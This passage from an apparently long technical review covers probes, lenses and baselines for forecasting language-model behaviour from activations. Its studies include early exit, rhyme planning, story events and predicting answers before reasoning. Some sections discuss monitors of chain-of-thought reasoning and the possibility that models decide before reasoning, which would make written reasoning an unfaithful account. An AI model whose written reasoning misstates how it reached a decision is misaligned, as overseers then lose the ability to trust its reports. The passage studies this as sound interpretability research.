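Suppose the agent calls its tool for exactly half of a set of requests. With no other information, the best possible loss is 1 bit per request. If V contains only linear classifiers, the best one might reduce the loss to 0.8 bits using counts of the words in the request, and to 0.5 bits using an activation. The text then has 0.2 bits of usable information and the activation has 0.5, although the activation has no more information in total. The model's layers have put some of the text's information into a form that a linear classifier can use, just as decryption would. Computation can increase usable information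 in this way, but it can't increase ordinary mutual information.

Uplift corresponds to the conditional version of usable information that *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes. It measures how much one source adds for a given set of predictors that already have another source. If adding the activation to the text lowers the loss from 0.80 to 0.45 bits, the activation adds 0.35 bits.

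This is why a tool's score means little without a text-only baseline, and why uplift depends on who or what reads the text. Activations can add a lot to the predictions of a classifier that counts words, but less to those of a strong language model. They would add nothing for a reader who could run the agent 50 times, since the researcher made the labels that way.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, show how much a baseline can change the interpretation of a probe's score. Their model, Qwen3-8B, follows a conversation between several people and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Before the model started to reason, a probe forecast its decision with an AUROC of 0.664. A classifier that used only word frequencies in the conversation reached 0.631, and the difference was well within the margin of error. They then fine-tuned the model to decide without reasoning. A probe at the same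 position now reached 0.997, against 0.621 for word frequencies. The prompt contained no more information than before, but the fine-tuned model had worked out its decision by the end of the prompt, where a linear probe could read it.

In the version that reasons, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.976 after the reasoning. But the text baseline was given only the conversation, so this doesn't show that the probe would beat a baseline that was also given the reasoning. The baseline needs all the text the model had processed when the researcher took the probe's reading.

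A test can also underrate a tool by giving it too little input. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack in its reasoning. With only the last activation, the oracle's answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness. With activations from the last 50 tokens, they averaged 2.10 and scored higher than Qwen3-8B's own answers to the same question, which it gave with the full text in view.

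### Shortcuts

A tool may beat its text-only baseline by picking up on an accidental feature of the test, and length is a common one. The longer a chain of thought already is, the more likely it is to end soon, so a probe can do well by detecting length alone. To control for this, Ivanova and colleagues sorted their test cases into 500-token length ranges and put equal numbers of positive and negative cases in each. For self-deletion, which tends to happen late in a conversation, they paired cases with the same number of turns and matched the length of Gemma's last reply.

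A probe can also learn which prompts tend to lead to the behavior. If the agent nearly always calls its tool for requests about loudness, the probe can predict the call just by recognizing the topic. Splitting the data by prompt keeps the probe from memorizing individual prompts. For these two tasks, Ivanova and colleagues also balanced the test set so that the numbers of positive and negative cases for each prompt differed by at most one, which meant that knowing the prompt did not help.

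Sometimes the positive and negative cases come from different sources. In Mendi and Bent's data, the moments for speaking came from scenarios written to contain a gap in the group's knowledge, while many of the silent moments came from ordinary dialogue. A probe could tell the two kinds of conversation apart without detecting any decision. When they compared only cases of the same type, the probe's score before reasoning fell close to the text baseline's.

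Monitors can also use the correctness of an answer as a shortcut. In one task, Ivanova and colleagues told Qwen3-32B that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer, and monitors had to judge whether the model had deferred to the professor or reached the answer independently. When the professor could be wrong, monitors scored an AUROC above 0.96, often just by checking whether the model's answer was right. In the final version of the task, the professor is always right.

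Text inversion matters most when a test hides part of the text. If a monitor sees only the second half of a chain of thought, a probe on the same half has an unfair advantage, because the activations it reads still carry information about the first half. The remedy is to show the monitor the whole chain of thought. To train oracles, Bauer and colleagues also made questions that resist text inversion. They had a language model divide a chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the first part's activations. The quality of these questions depends on how well that model can predict what activations contain.

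Choosing the layer that scores best on the test data inflates the score, because some layers score well by chance. With 20 positive and 180 negative cases, the AUROC of a probe with no predictive power varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.07. The best of 32 independent probes of this kind would average about 0.64. Probes on neighboring layers give similar results, so the real inflation is smaller, but it could still be mistaken for a real effect. Mendi and Bent avoided this problem by choosing the layer using only the training data.

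The simplest shortcut for a tool is to pick up an answer that the text already states. By the end of its reasoning, Mendi and Bent's model has often written down why it should speak. A probe at that point agreed well with the stated reason, but this agreement largely disappeared when they measured before the reasoning began. The late probe may have been detecting what the model had just written. To rule this out, a researcher can measure earlier or discard every case in which the text already gives the answer.

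### Control tasks, and information that a model does not use

A flexible probe may learn the answer from its training data instead of finding it in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, another early language model. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorizing each word's tag.

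A linear probe identified 97.2 percent of the real parts of speech and 71.2 percent of the random tags. A small neural network scored 97.3 percent on the real parts of speech and 92.8 percent on the random tags. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, and it was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's high score on real parts of speech is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

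Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4 points). The first-layer probes may have been more accurate simply because that layer makes it easier to identify each word.

A researcher can check a forecasting test by shuffling the outcomes among the requests and training the probe again. Mendi and Bent did this with a probe that sorted conversations into five types. Guessing should have given a balanced accuracy of 0.20, but the probe reached about 0.29 with shuffled labels. They used 0.29 as the baseline for the real result, 0.506.

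Pimentel and colleagues reject the reasoning behind control tasks. They argue that if the aim is to measure how much information activations contain, a better probe always gives a better estimate, and finding the information is no different from learning the task. They recommend using the best probe available and subtracting the information a simpler source already provides. When they did this, BERT's activations did better in only five of eleven languages than a baseline that used each word without its sentence.

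The choice of predictor for a forecasting test depends on the question. To learn whether activations help predict a behavior at all, a researcher should compare the best available predictor that uses activations with the best one that doesn't. To learn what the model has already computed, the researcher needs a simple probe, because a powerful enough predictor could reconstruct the prompt from the activations and compute the answer itself.

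Passing a control task or beating a text baseline doesn't show that the model uses the information a probe reads. Suppose the agent's activations encode the length of each request, and short requests tend to be followed by more calls. A probe that reads length will forecast calls, pass a control task and perhaps beat a weak text baseline, even if length doesn't affect the agent's choice.

Mehrafarin and Konstas's experiments suggest that models leave useful information unused. The researchers copied activations from a chain of thought, one at a time, into a run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. Some of these activations made the model give the right answer, even though the chain of thought they came from had ended in a wrong one.

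### "Before the Choice"

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) reports a carefully planned test that failed for reasons that illustrate several of these problems. Sion wanted to know whether a model that chooses between two paths represents the one it doesn't take. The target is something the model never writes, so this is not a forecast in the usual sense, but the test has the same structure and needs the same baselines.

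Sion gave Gemma 4 31B puzzles written as lists of rules. Two actions, A and B, each led through a chain of labeled states to a reward, and the model had to answer with the letter of the better one. Sion recorded the activation just before the answer and trained a probe to identify, from six candidates, the second state on the path not taken. A pair of related puzzles counted as correct only if the probe was right on both, so random guessing would succeed on 1 of 36 pairs, or 0.028. Sion fixed the probe and the criteria in advance and opened the test data once.

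On 293 pairs, the probe scored 0.020. A baseline that used seven simple features of the text and the model's choice of A or B, but no activations, scored 0.195. A comparison with chance alone would have suggested only that the probe was useless. The baseline also shows that the puzzles contained clues the probe missed.

An earlier version of the test had the opposite problem. Its target was the last state on the path not taken. In all 300 pilot puzzles, that state had the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a predictor could find it without following any path. Sion noticed this before collecting activations and changed the target.

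Follow-up experiments on the development data showed that the probe couldn't identify even states that the prompt stated outright, so the failed test was evidence about the probe rather than Gemma. The probe had matched activations against representations of the candidate labels taken out of context, and these representations did not work. A new probe used activations from the places where the model had read each label and scored 0.688 on pairs. But the puzzles had only two states at the second step, one on each path. A control that identified the state on the chosen path and picked the other one scored 0.818, so the new probe might have been doing the same thing.

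Sion then designed puzzles in which elimination could not work. The path not taken now forked, with one branch leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. The two puzzles in each pair had these outcomes swapped. The changed rules came after the labels in the prompt, so the labels' activations were identical in both puzzles and could not reveal the answer.

Sion first planned to count the pairs in which the probe got both puzzles right, and assumed a chance level of 0.25. Simulations showed that this level was wrong, because a guesser that always gives opposite answers to the two puzzles, without knowing which is which, gets both right half the time. Before collecting the data, Sion switched to scoring each puzzle separately against 0.5.

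The new test also included positive controls, which are questions that a working probe should be able to answer. In the first round, the probe had to name the first state on the chosen path. It was right only 40 percent of the time, and the required score was 80 percent, so Sion treated its failure on the other path as inconclusive. With more training data and a better layer, the probe reached 89 percent. It could also tell which branch of the chosen path led to the reward 76 percent of the time. For the other path, it was right 52.1 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, but it was right 70 percent of the time when the changed rules came before the labels.

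Sion does not conclude that Gemma ignores the other path, because a different probe might find what this one missed. Sion did not run a further test with about 600 new sets of puzzles, since it would have had only about a 35 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one observed.

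## Predicting upcoming words from a model's middle layers

Gemma's output didn't include the path it didn't take, so the failures of Sion's probe were hard to interpret. Forecasts of the next word are much easier to check. The model produces that word almost at once, along with an exact probability for every alternative, so researchers can test a forecast at every token of any text. Lenses make this forecast from an activation partway through the model's layers.

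### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

Each layer of a language model adds an update to the activation. If F_k is everything that layer k adds and the model has L layers, the scores for the next token follow from the activation after layer ℓ like this:

scores = LayerNorm[h_ℓ + F_{ℓ+1} + … + F_L] W_U

LayerNorm is a standard rescaling of the numbers, and W_U is the model's final matrix. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, sets all the remaining updates to zero:

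LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm[h_ℓ] W_U

Suppose a model has three layers, activations of two numbers and a vocabulary of three words, and it has read "The Eiffel Tower is in". Leaving out LayerNorm, the final matrix computes a score for each word from the activation. The score for "the" is the first number, the score for "Paris" is the second, and the score for "Rome" is the average of the two. The activation after layer 1 is (2, 0). Layers 2 and 3 each add (−1, 2), so it becomes (1, 2) and then (0, 4). To get probabilities, the model takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the total of the exponentials.

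| Reading | Numbers decoded | "the" | "Rome" | "Paris" | Divergence from final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens after layer 1 | (2, 0) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 2.62 bits |
| Logit lens after layer 2 | (1, 2) | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.45 bits |
| Tuned lens after layer 2 | (0.5, 3) | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.09 bits |
| Final output | (0, 4) | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0 |

After layer 1, the logit lens's top guess is "the". "Paris" takes the lead after layer 2, and layer 3 raises its probability to 0.87. The last column is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final probabilities p and the lens's probabilities q:

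D(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) log₂ [p(v) / q(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when p and q are equal, and large when the lens gives little probability to tokens that are likely under the model.

On real models, the logit lens is less dependable. It works reasonably well for GPT-2, but Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that it fails on several later models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top guess at more than half of the layers was often the last token the model had read. It is also biased toward some words and against others. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average word probabilities diverged from those of the final output by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, two complete models, Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

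Belrose and colleagues trace these faults to two causes. The updates that the logit lens sets to zero are not zero on average, and different layers represent the same feature in different ways. The tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix A_ℓ and a constant b_ℓ for each layer:

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Suppose layer 3 of the toy model adds (−0.5, 1) on average over many texts. A tuned lens for layer 2 could learn to add that amount in advance. It would then decode (0.5, 3) instead of (1, 2), and its divergence from the final output would fall from 0.45 bits to 0.09. On real models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and better at predicting text.

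The researchers train the lens by adjusting A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimize its average KL divergence from the model's final output. This score is already a forecasting test, because the labels are the model's own output probabilities and the researchers evaluate the lens on text they kept out of its training. If the model is about to predict the wrong word, a lens that predicts the right one scores worse. Belrose and colleagues chose this target partly because a probe trained on correct answers can learn things that the model has not.

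The score lacks a text-only baseline. Belrose and colleagues compared their lens mainly with the logit lens, so their results show which lens predicts better, but not how much either adds to what a good reader could predict from the text alone.

### When a prediction settles

If a middle layer already gives the same next word as the last one, software can skip the layers in between and save time. This is early exit. (The same name also covers cutting a model's written reasoning short, which is a separate technique.) The usual rule is to stop at the first layer where the most likely token is likely enough:

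max_v q_ℓ(v) ≥ λ

Here q_ℓ(v) is the probability that the reading at layer ℓ gives to token v, and λ is a threshold between 0 and 1. With the toy model's logit lens, a threshold of 0.6 would stop the computation after layer 1 and print "the", which is wrong, while 0.7 would let all three layers run. Confidence at a middle layer is thus a fallible forecast that the later layers won't change the result.

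Early exit looked promising on older models. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022) introduced CALM, a system that decides, for each token, at which layer to stop. In an example summary of a news article, CALM needed every layer for only a few tokens. Lower confidence thresholds saved more computation, but the text generally differed more from the full model's output. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) points out that CALM's experiments used mostly small models, and that the method needs extra data and time to calibrate.

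*LayerSkip* (2024) trains models for early exit by randomly skipping layers, later ones more often, and penalizing errors in predictions made from earlier layers. When the model generates text, its early layers draft tokens and the remaining layers check and correct them. This made summarization up to 2.16 times as fast and coding up to 1.82 times as fast. Because these models are trained to predict well from early layers, they are weak evidence about how early ordinary models reach their final predictions.

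In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) estimated the largest share of layers that ordinary models could skip. Their exit rule compared each layer's scores with those of the final layer, which no real system has when deciding whether to stop, and stopped once the two were similar enough. They chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most five percentage points. The table shows the share of layers skipped on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

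| Model | Layers skipped on MMLU | Layers skipped on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that early exit is losing its value as models improve, though OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, released in 2025, is a clear exception. They also found that larger models in a family usually offer more opportunity for early exit, while models that send each token through only some of their parts offer less. Training also reduces the opportunity. Across Pythia 12B's published training checkpoints, the middle layers became less similar to the final one. The predictions of an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B also settled in later layers than those of the version without that tuning.

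Despite these results, the next word may still be predictable before the last layer in modern models. The exit rule required the whole set of scores to be similar, but a model that always writes its top choice needs only the top token to be right. The rule also applied the model's final matrix to the middle layers, as the logit lens does, and a trained translation might find the same prediction earlier. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning or extra output components can make early exit work better. The layer at which a prediction settles therefore depends on the method used to read it, as does the amount of usable information.

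### Where a behavior shows and where it can be changed

A lens can read other parts of a model besides the activation that passes from layer to layer, including the inputs and outputs of the attention and MLP steps. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) used their method, OmniLens, to train 482 lenses on LLaMA-3.3-70B, six for each of its 80 layers and two more.

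The obstacle was cost. For activations of d numbers, a tuned lens has to learn a matrix with d² entries. OmniLens learns two thin matrices instead:

A = I + (α/r) B C

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged, and α is a fixed scale. C has r rows and B has r columns. With d = 4,096 and r = 64, six of these lenses together have about 19 percent as many parameters as one tuned lens. On GPT-2, the top token from a lens of this kind matched that of a full tuned lens 89 percent of the time at the final layer, and less often in early layers.

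Pettyjohn and colleagues used their many lenses to test whether the places where a behavior is easiest to read are also the best places to change it. In an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, they measured how often toxic words appeared among the lenses' guesses at each of the six types of location. They subtracted a direction associated with toxicity from the activations at each location, then measured how toxic the model's text was. Toxic words appeared least often at the outputs of the MLP steps, yet changing those outputs reduced toxic text the most. Changing the inputs to the same steps made the text more toxic, even though toxic words appeared often there.

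The rank correlation between visibility and effectiveness was −0.43. With only six types of location, a correlation of that size could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that readable places are generally bad places to intervene. But the MLP results show that a researcher can't assume they are good ones, which fits the gap between prediction and control that Bhalla and colleagues described.

In another experiment, lens readings helped researchers choose which layer to use for an intervention. Some questions require a model to recall one fact before it can use another, and models often fail at the first step. The researchers ran the model on two prompts, one that stated the intermediate fact and one that left it implicit, then added the difference between the two activations to the model's computation. This raised the probability of the correct answer about fivefold in the 70B model. With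 a strong version of the intervention, using the layer chosen from the lens readings achieved 82 percent of the largest possible gain, compared with 66 percent for always using the final layer.

### Words further ahead

The activation that produces the next word may also carry information about the words after it. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Future Lens* on GPT-J-6B, which has 28 layers. In one example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They tried to predict both "New" and "York" from a single activation at "in".

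The researchers compared four methods. Two were linear. One predicted the later token's scores directly, and the other predicted the final-layer activation at the later position, which GPT-J's own final matrix then decoded. The other two transplanted the activation into GPT-J while it was processing an unrelated prompt. The model might then continue with "New York City" even though the new prompt doesn't mention Madison Square Garden. One of these methods used a fixed prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". The other used ten artificial tokens that the researchers optimized to draw out as much information as possible.

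The optimized prompt worked best, predicting the token after the next one with more than 48 percent accuracy at its best layer. A baseline that used only how often pairs of words occur together reached 20.1 percent. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, around layer 14, whereas predictions of the immediate next token were best at the last layer. The method predicted the token after the next one correctly 95 percent of the time when GPT-J was over 90 percent confident about its next token, and 26 percent of the time when that confidence was below 30 percent.

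Accuracy fell only slowly with distance. On names that span several tokens, it was 44 percent for the first token after the next one, 42 percent for the second and 37 percent for the third. But the transplant methods, as Pal and colleagues define them, also give the model the tokens that GPT-J wrote in between, which helps it predict the later ones. For example, the model already has "New" in its input when it predicts "York". A language model given those same tokens without the activation would be a stricter baseline than word pairs. Pal and colleagues also tested only at places where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token of the original text, which probably selects easier passages.

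### Deliberate preparation or a by-product

An activation might predict later words for two different reasons, which *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help with a later word, even though it is useless for the next one. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the next word, and the same information happens to be useful later. For example, a model writing about a football match needs the topic for the next word and for the twenty after it.

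Training can produce pre-caching even though each prediction concerns only one token. Later positions attend to earlier activations, so an error at token 20 also adjusts how the model computes its activation at token 12. Wu and colleagues blocked these adjustments, so that the computation at each position improved only its own prediction, and called this myopic training. Myopic models can still read earlier activations, but training doesn't reward them for making those activations useful to later predictions. If they do much worse than normal models, preparing activations for later tokens must matter to normal models' performance.

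An artificial task showed that models can learn to prepare. The model reads a stream of random numbers x_n, each with a switch z_n that is either 0 or 1, and has to output

y_n = z_n Σ_{i=1}^{10} sin(10 x_{n−i}) + (1 − z_n) x_n

When the switch is 0, the answer is the current number. When it is 1, the answer is a sum of ten sines, one for each of the last ten numbers. Computing each sine as its number arrives helps the model with later answers, though the answer at that position never uses it. Probes found these sines in the activations of normally trained models. When the switch was on 30 percent of the time, the normal model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

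On ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. Wu and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models from scratch and got a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training (lower is better). A version that couldn't use any earlier token got 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94 percent of the benefit of the earlier text. Preparation mattered more in larger models in experiments with Pythia, but the largest had 2.8 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards.

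In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained tiny models on simple children's stories and found a larger gap, with a loss of 3.29 for myopic training and 2.53 for normal training. Probes for grammatical features did about equally well on both kinds of model, so preparation seems to help with something other than basic syntax. Rofin and colleagues also describe a third way for such features to arise. A model uses the same weights at every position, so a computation it learned because it helps at one position also runs at others, where it may be useless.

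They then tested whether prepared features are what make later words predictable. For each of the SAE features they studied in Gemma 2 2B, they removed the feature at one position i and measured how much the model's predictions changed:

Q = (d_{i+2} + d_{i+3} + …) / d_{i+1}

Here d_{i+1} is the change in the prediction of the next token, and the other terms are the changes for later tokens. A feature with a high Q mostly affects predictions of later tokens, as a prepared feature would. Rofin and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions further on, and found that these maps relied less on features with a high Q.

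So models do prepare for later words, but in Gemma 2 the forecasts seem to draw mostly on information that serves the next word. If that holds for other models, a tool that correctly predicts a word several tokens ahead has usually detected information the model uses to predict the next word, which also limits what can follow, rather than a plan.

### Rhymes

Preparing ahead should help a model write a rhyming couplet, because the second line has to lead up to the rhyming word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of such preparation in Claude Opus 4.6 with the rabbit couplet. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had earlier studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with transcoders, which are networks that imitate a model's layers using more readable features. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) describe that work as evidence that the information guiding the rhyme moves to the line break. They note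 that training transcoders is almost like training a second model, and set out to test other models with simpler methods.

The first experiment used ordinary text as a control. Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B continued 1,000 passages, and linear probes were trained to predict the token a given number of steps ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, it overlapped with a baseline that used only word frequency, at every layer of all three models. Probes trained on more text might predict further ahead, but this result suggests that activations don't generally reveal specific words at that distance.

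In couplets, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, and probes on the activation at the break predicted it far better than the eight-token probes had predicted tokens in ordinary text. Much of that advantage could come from the first line, since anyone who reads "She felt a sudden sense of fright" can guess "night" without any activations. Ma and Rui point out that attention may simply gather information about the rhyme at the line break, without the model ever using it there.

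To find out, they copied activations between runs. They took the activation at the line break after a first line ending in "fear", put it into a run whose first line ended in "fright", and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". They tried the same thing with the activation at the last word of the line. With the activations at all layers replaced, the rhyme changed this often:

| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
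|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. In its early layers, the last word of the line controlled the rhyme, but from around layer 30 the line break did. Ma and Rui traced this change to five attention heads, the units that bring in information from earlier positions. Changing only what those five heads carried from the last word to the break switched the rhyme 57 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for replacing the whole activation at the best single layer. These percentages come from only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too large to be explained by the small sample.

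Probes at the line break could predict the rhyme in all three models, so a high score there did not mean that the model used the information.

### Events in a story

Forecasts can reach further ahead if they don't have to name exact words. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 long stories each. Another model, GPT-6 Sol, found 23,355 main events in the stories and labeled each by what it changed, using one or more of three labels: a character's inner state, a relationship between characters, or the outside world. Three people checked the events in 30 of the stories, and 92 percent of those events were accepted by at least two of them.

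The researchers trained probes to predict, from the end of each event, the labels of the next event, the one after that, and so on. They scored the probes by average precision, which is high when events with a label rank above events without it. For the next event, the probes on Gemma 4 31B scored 0.75, while a constant guess scored 0.47. In all four models, the probes beat constant guessing at least four events ahead.

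Jung and colleagues then added a text-only baseline. They used a separate text-embedding model to convert the story so far into 3,072 numbers and trained the same type of probe on those. One version embedded the whole text at once, and the other embedded it in parts and took the average. For the next event, probes trained on activations beat both versions in all four models, by 0.04 to 0.09 over the better one. From the second event onward, they never clearly beat both.

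Most of the apparent foresight may therefore come from what a reader could infer from the story. If two characters have just quarreled, their relationship is likely to change soon, whatever the model has computed. Even the advantage for the next event might shrink when compared with a better text-based predictor. Jung and colleagues used linear predictors on text embeddings, and they write that stronger ones still need testing.

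They also tried to steer two of the models with the direction their probe had learned for relationship events. In OLMo-3.1-32B, a strong push raised the share of these events by 17 percentage points, and the opposite push lowered it by 24. An even stronger push had larger effects but sometimes made the text repetitive or incoherent. In Gemma, whose next events were the most predictable, strong pushes in either direction reduced the share of relationship events, and much of the text degenerated. The steering ran throughout each story, so even the OLMo results don't show that the activation at the end of one event determines the next.

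### Which tools the test favors

Upcoming words are the easiest labels to get for a forecasting test, since every token provides one. They work well for comparing two lenses of the same kind, such as the logit lens and the tuned lens. They are less suitable for comparing tools with different aims, because they favor tools that were trained to predict text, such as tuned lenses and activation oracles.

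The Jacobian lens has no such training, and the words it reports need not be words the model later writes. According to Pettyjohn and colleagues, its developers observed that tuned lenses can "skip ahead" past intermediate steps. Suppose a model has to name the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. It might represent "France" in its middle layers and "euro" only later. A tuned lens that has learned how such computations usually end could report "euro" from the activation for "France". It would then score better at predicting the next word than a lens that reported "France", even if "France" was the more accurate reading of that layer.

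The second lens would do better if the test asked how the model would answer a different question. A forecaster who knows that the model has identified France can predict its answer if the question asks for the country's capital or language instead. Knowing only that the next word is "euro" isn't enough, because many countries use the euro.

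## Predicting answers and actions before the reasoning is written

Several studies report that they can forecast a model's final answer or action from its activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The answer or action can come thousands of tokens later. Some researchers take this as evidence that models decide first and reason afterward, which would make the chain of thought a poor guide to why a model acted. Other studies could forecast almost nothing until the reasoning was nearly finished. The disagreement also matters for judging tools, because an early forecast might reflect a decision the model has already made or only what the prompt makes obvious.

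### A probe that can decline to forecast

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, wanted to save computation. If a probe can predict the model's answer from the prompt, software can return that answer immediately and skip the reasoning.

Ashok and May prompted Llama 3.1 8B to explain each answer before giving it. One question asked whether osteoclasts, a type of cell, deposit bone or resorb it. The prompt ended with "Explanation:", and they recorded the activation at that colon in layer 18 of 32. They then trained a linear probe to predict the answer the model went on to give, whether or not it was correct. The 27 datasets covered multiple-choice questions, sentiment, news topics, toxic comments and fact-checking. For the multiple-choice questions, they kept only the correct option and one random wrong one, so a guess would be right half the time.

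The probe beat guessing on all eight multiple-choice datasets, though by very different margins. It matched the model's eventual answer 88 percent of the time on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, but did much worse on medical exam questions. Ashok and May therefore had it forecast only when its confidence was high enough, an approach they took from conformal prediction.

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of possible outcomes with a known error rate. In an example with invented numbers, a researcher studying the earlier agent with the volume control accepts an error rate of 10 percent and has 19 validation requests.

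1. For each validation request, the researcher takes the probability that the probe gave to what the agent actually did and subtracts it from 1. The result is large when the probe was badly wrong.
2. The researcher sorts the 19 results from smallest to largest and takes the 18th, since 18 is 90 percent of 19 + 1. Suppose its value is 0.7.
3. For a new request, the researcher keeps every outcome whose result would be 0.7 or less, which means every outcome with a probability of at least 0.3.

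If the probe gives a tool call a probability of 0.85, only "call" remains in the set, and that is the forecast. If it gives 0.6, both outcomes remain, and there is no forecast. The set will contain the true outcome at least 90 percent of the time, because the new request's result is equally likely to land at any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, and the true outcome stays in the set if that place is among the first 18. This requires only that the new request comes from the same source as the validation requests.

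The 90 percent applies to all requests, though, including those where the set contains both outcomes and so cannot be wrong. If half of the sets contain both outcomes, up to 20 percent of the forecasts of a single outcome could be wrong.

Ashok and May explain this method but use a simpler rule in their experiments. They look for the lowest confidence cutoff at which at least 90 percent of the validation forecasts are right. With 200 validation requests, the search might look like this:

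| Lowest confidence allowed | Forecasts made | Forecasts right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 120 | 102 | 85% |
| 0.8 | 80 | 73 | 91% |
| 0.9 | 40 | 38 | 95% |

The cutoff would be 0.8, so the probe would forecast 80 of the 200 outcomes and the model would reason through the other 120. If no cutoff reaches 90 percent, the model always reasons. This rule controls the error rate among the probe's forecasts, which is what an operator cares about, but the mathematical guarantee doesn't apply to this rule. The researcher picks the cutoff because it did well on one validation set, so accuracy on new data may be somewhat lower.

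With this rule, the system needed 65 percent less computation on average, and no dataset lost more than 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. Average accuracy rose slightly, because the probe's wrong forecasts tended to fall on questions the model would have got wrong anyway. Savings varied widely, with a low of 4.7 percent. When Ashok and May tested probes on datasets left out of training, the average saving rose to 81 percent, but accuracy fell by 2.3 points.

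The same method could forecast other behavior. For 83 percent of a set of harmless and malicious requests, the probe was confident enough to predict whether the model would refuse, and over 90 percent of those predictions were right. It was confident much less often about whether the model would break a required output format, and it made no predictions on one of the three datasets for JSON, a structured data format. Predictions were also less accurate for longer outputs, though the correlation was weak (about −0.06).

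Ashok and May did not compare the probe with a predictor that uses only the text. This hardly matters if the goal is to save computation. But a classifier that counts words can tell most positive film reviews from negative ones, and its answers will usually match the model's. On such tasks, the probe's success is weak evidence that the model has already chosen its answer.

### Cutting the reasoning short

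In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) made such forecasts throughout the chain of thought in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They used exam questions from MMLU, which mostly require recall, and harder graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. At each point in the reasoning, they used three methods to try to predict which of four letters the model would finally choose.

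The first was an attention probe, which they trained on chains of thought cut off at random lengths. The second was forced answering, in which they stopped the reasoning, inserted text that closed it and opened an answer, and measured the model's probability for each letter. For the third, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the partial reasoning and named the letter that R1 or GPT-OSS seemed likely to choose.

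On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the text monitor caught up only later. On the harder questions, all three started with low accuracy and improved together, at least for R1. Boppana and colleagues quantified this by fitting a curve to each method's accuracy over the course of the reasoning and comparing the slopes. The difference between the probe's slope and the monitor's is large when the probe is right from the start, because its curve is almost flat while the monitor's climbs, and near zero when each new stretch of reasoning helps both methods equally.

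| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

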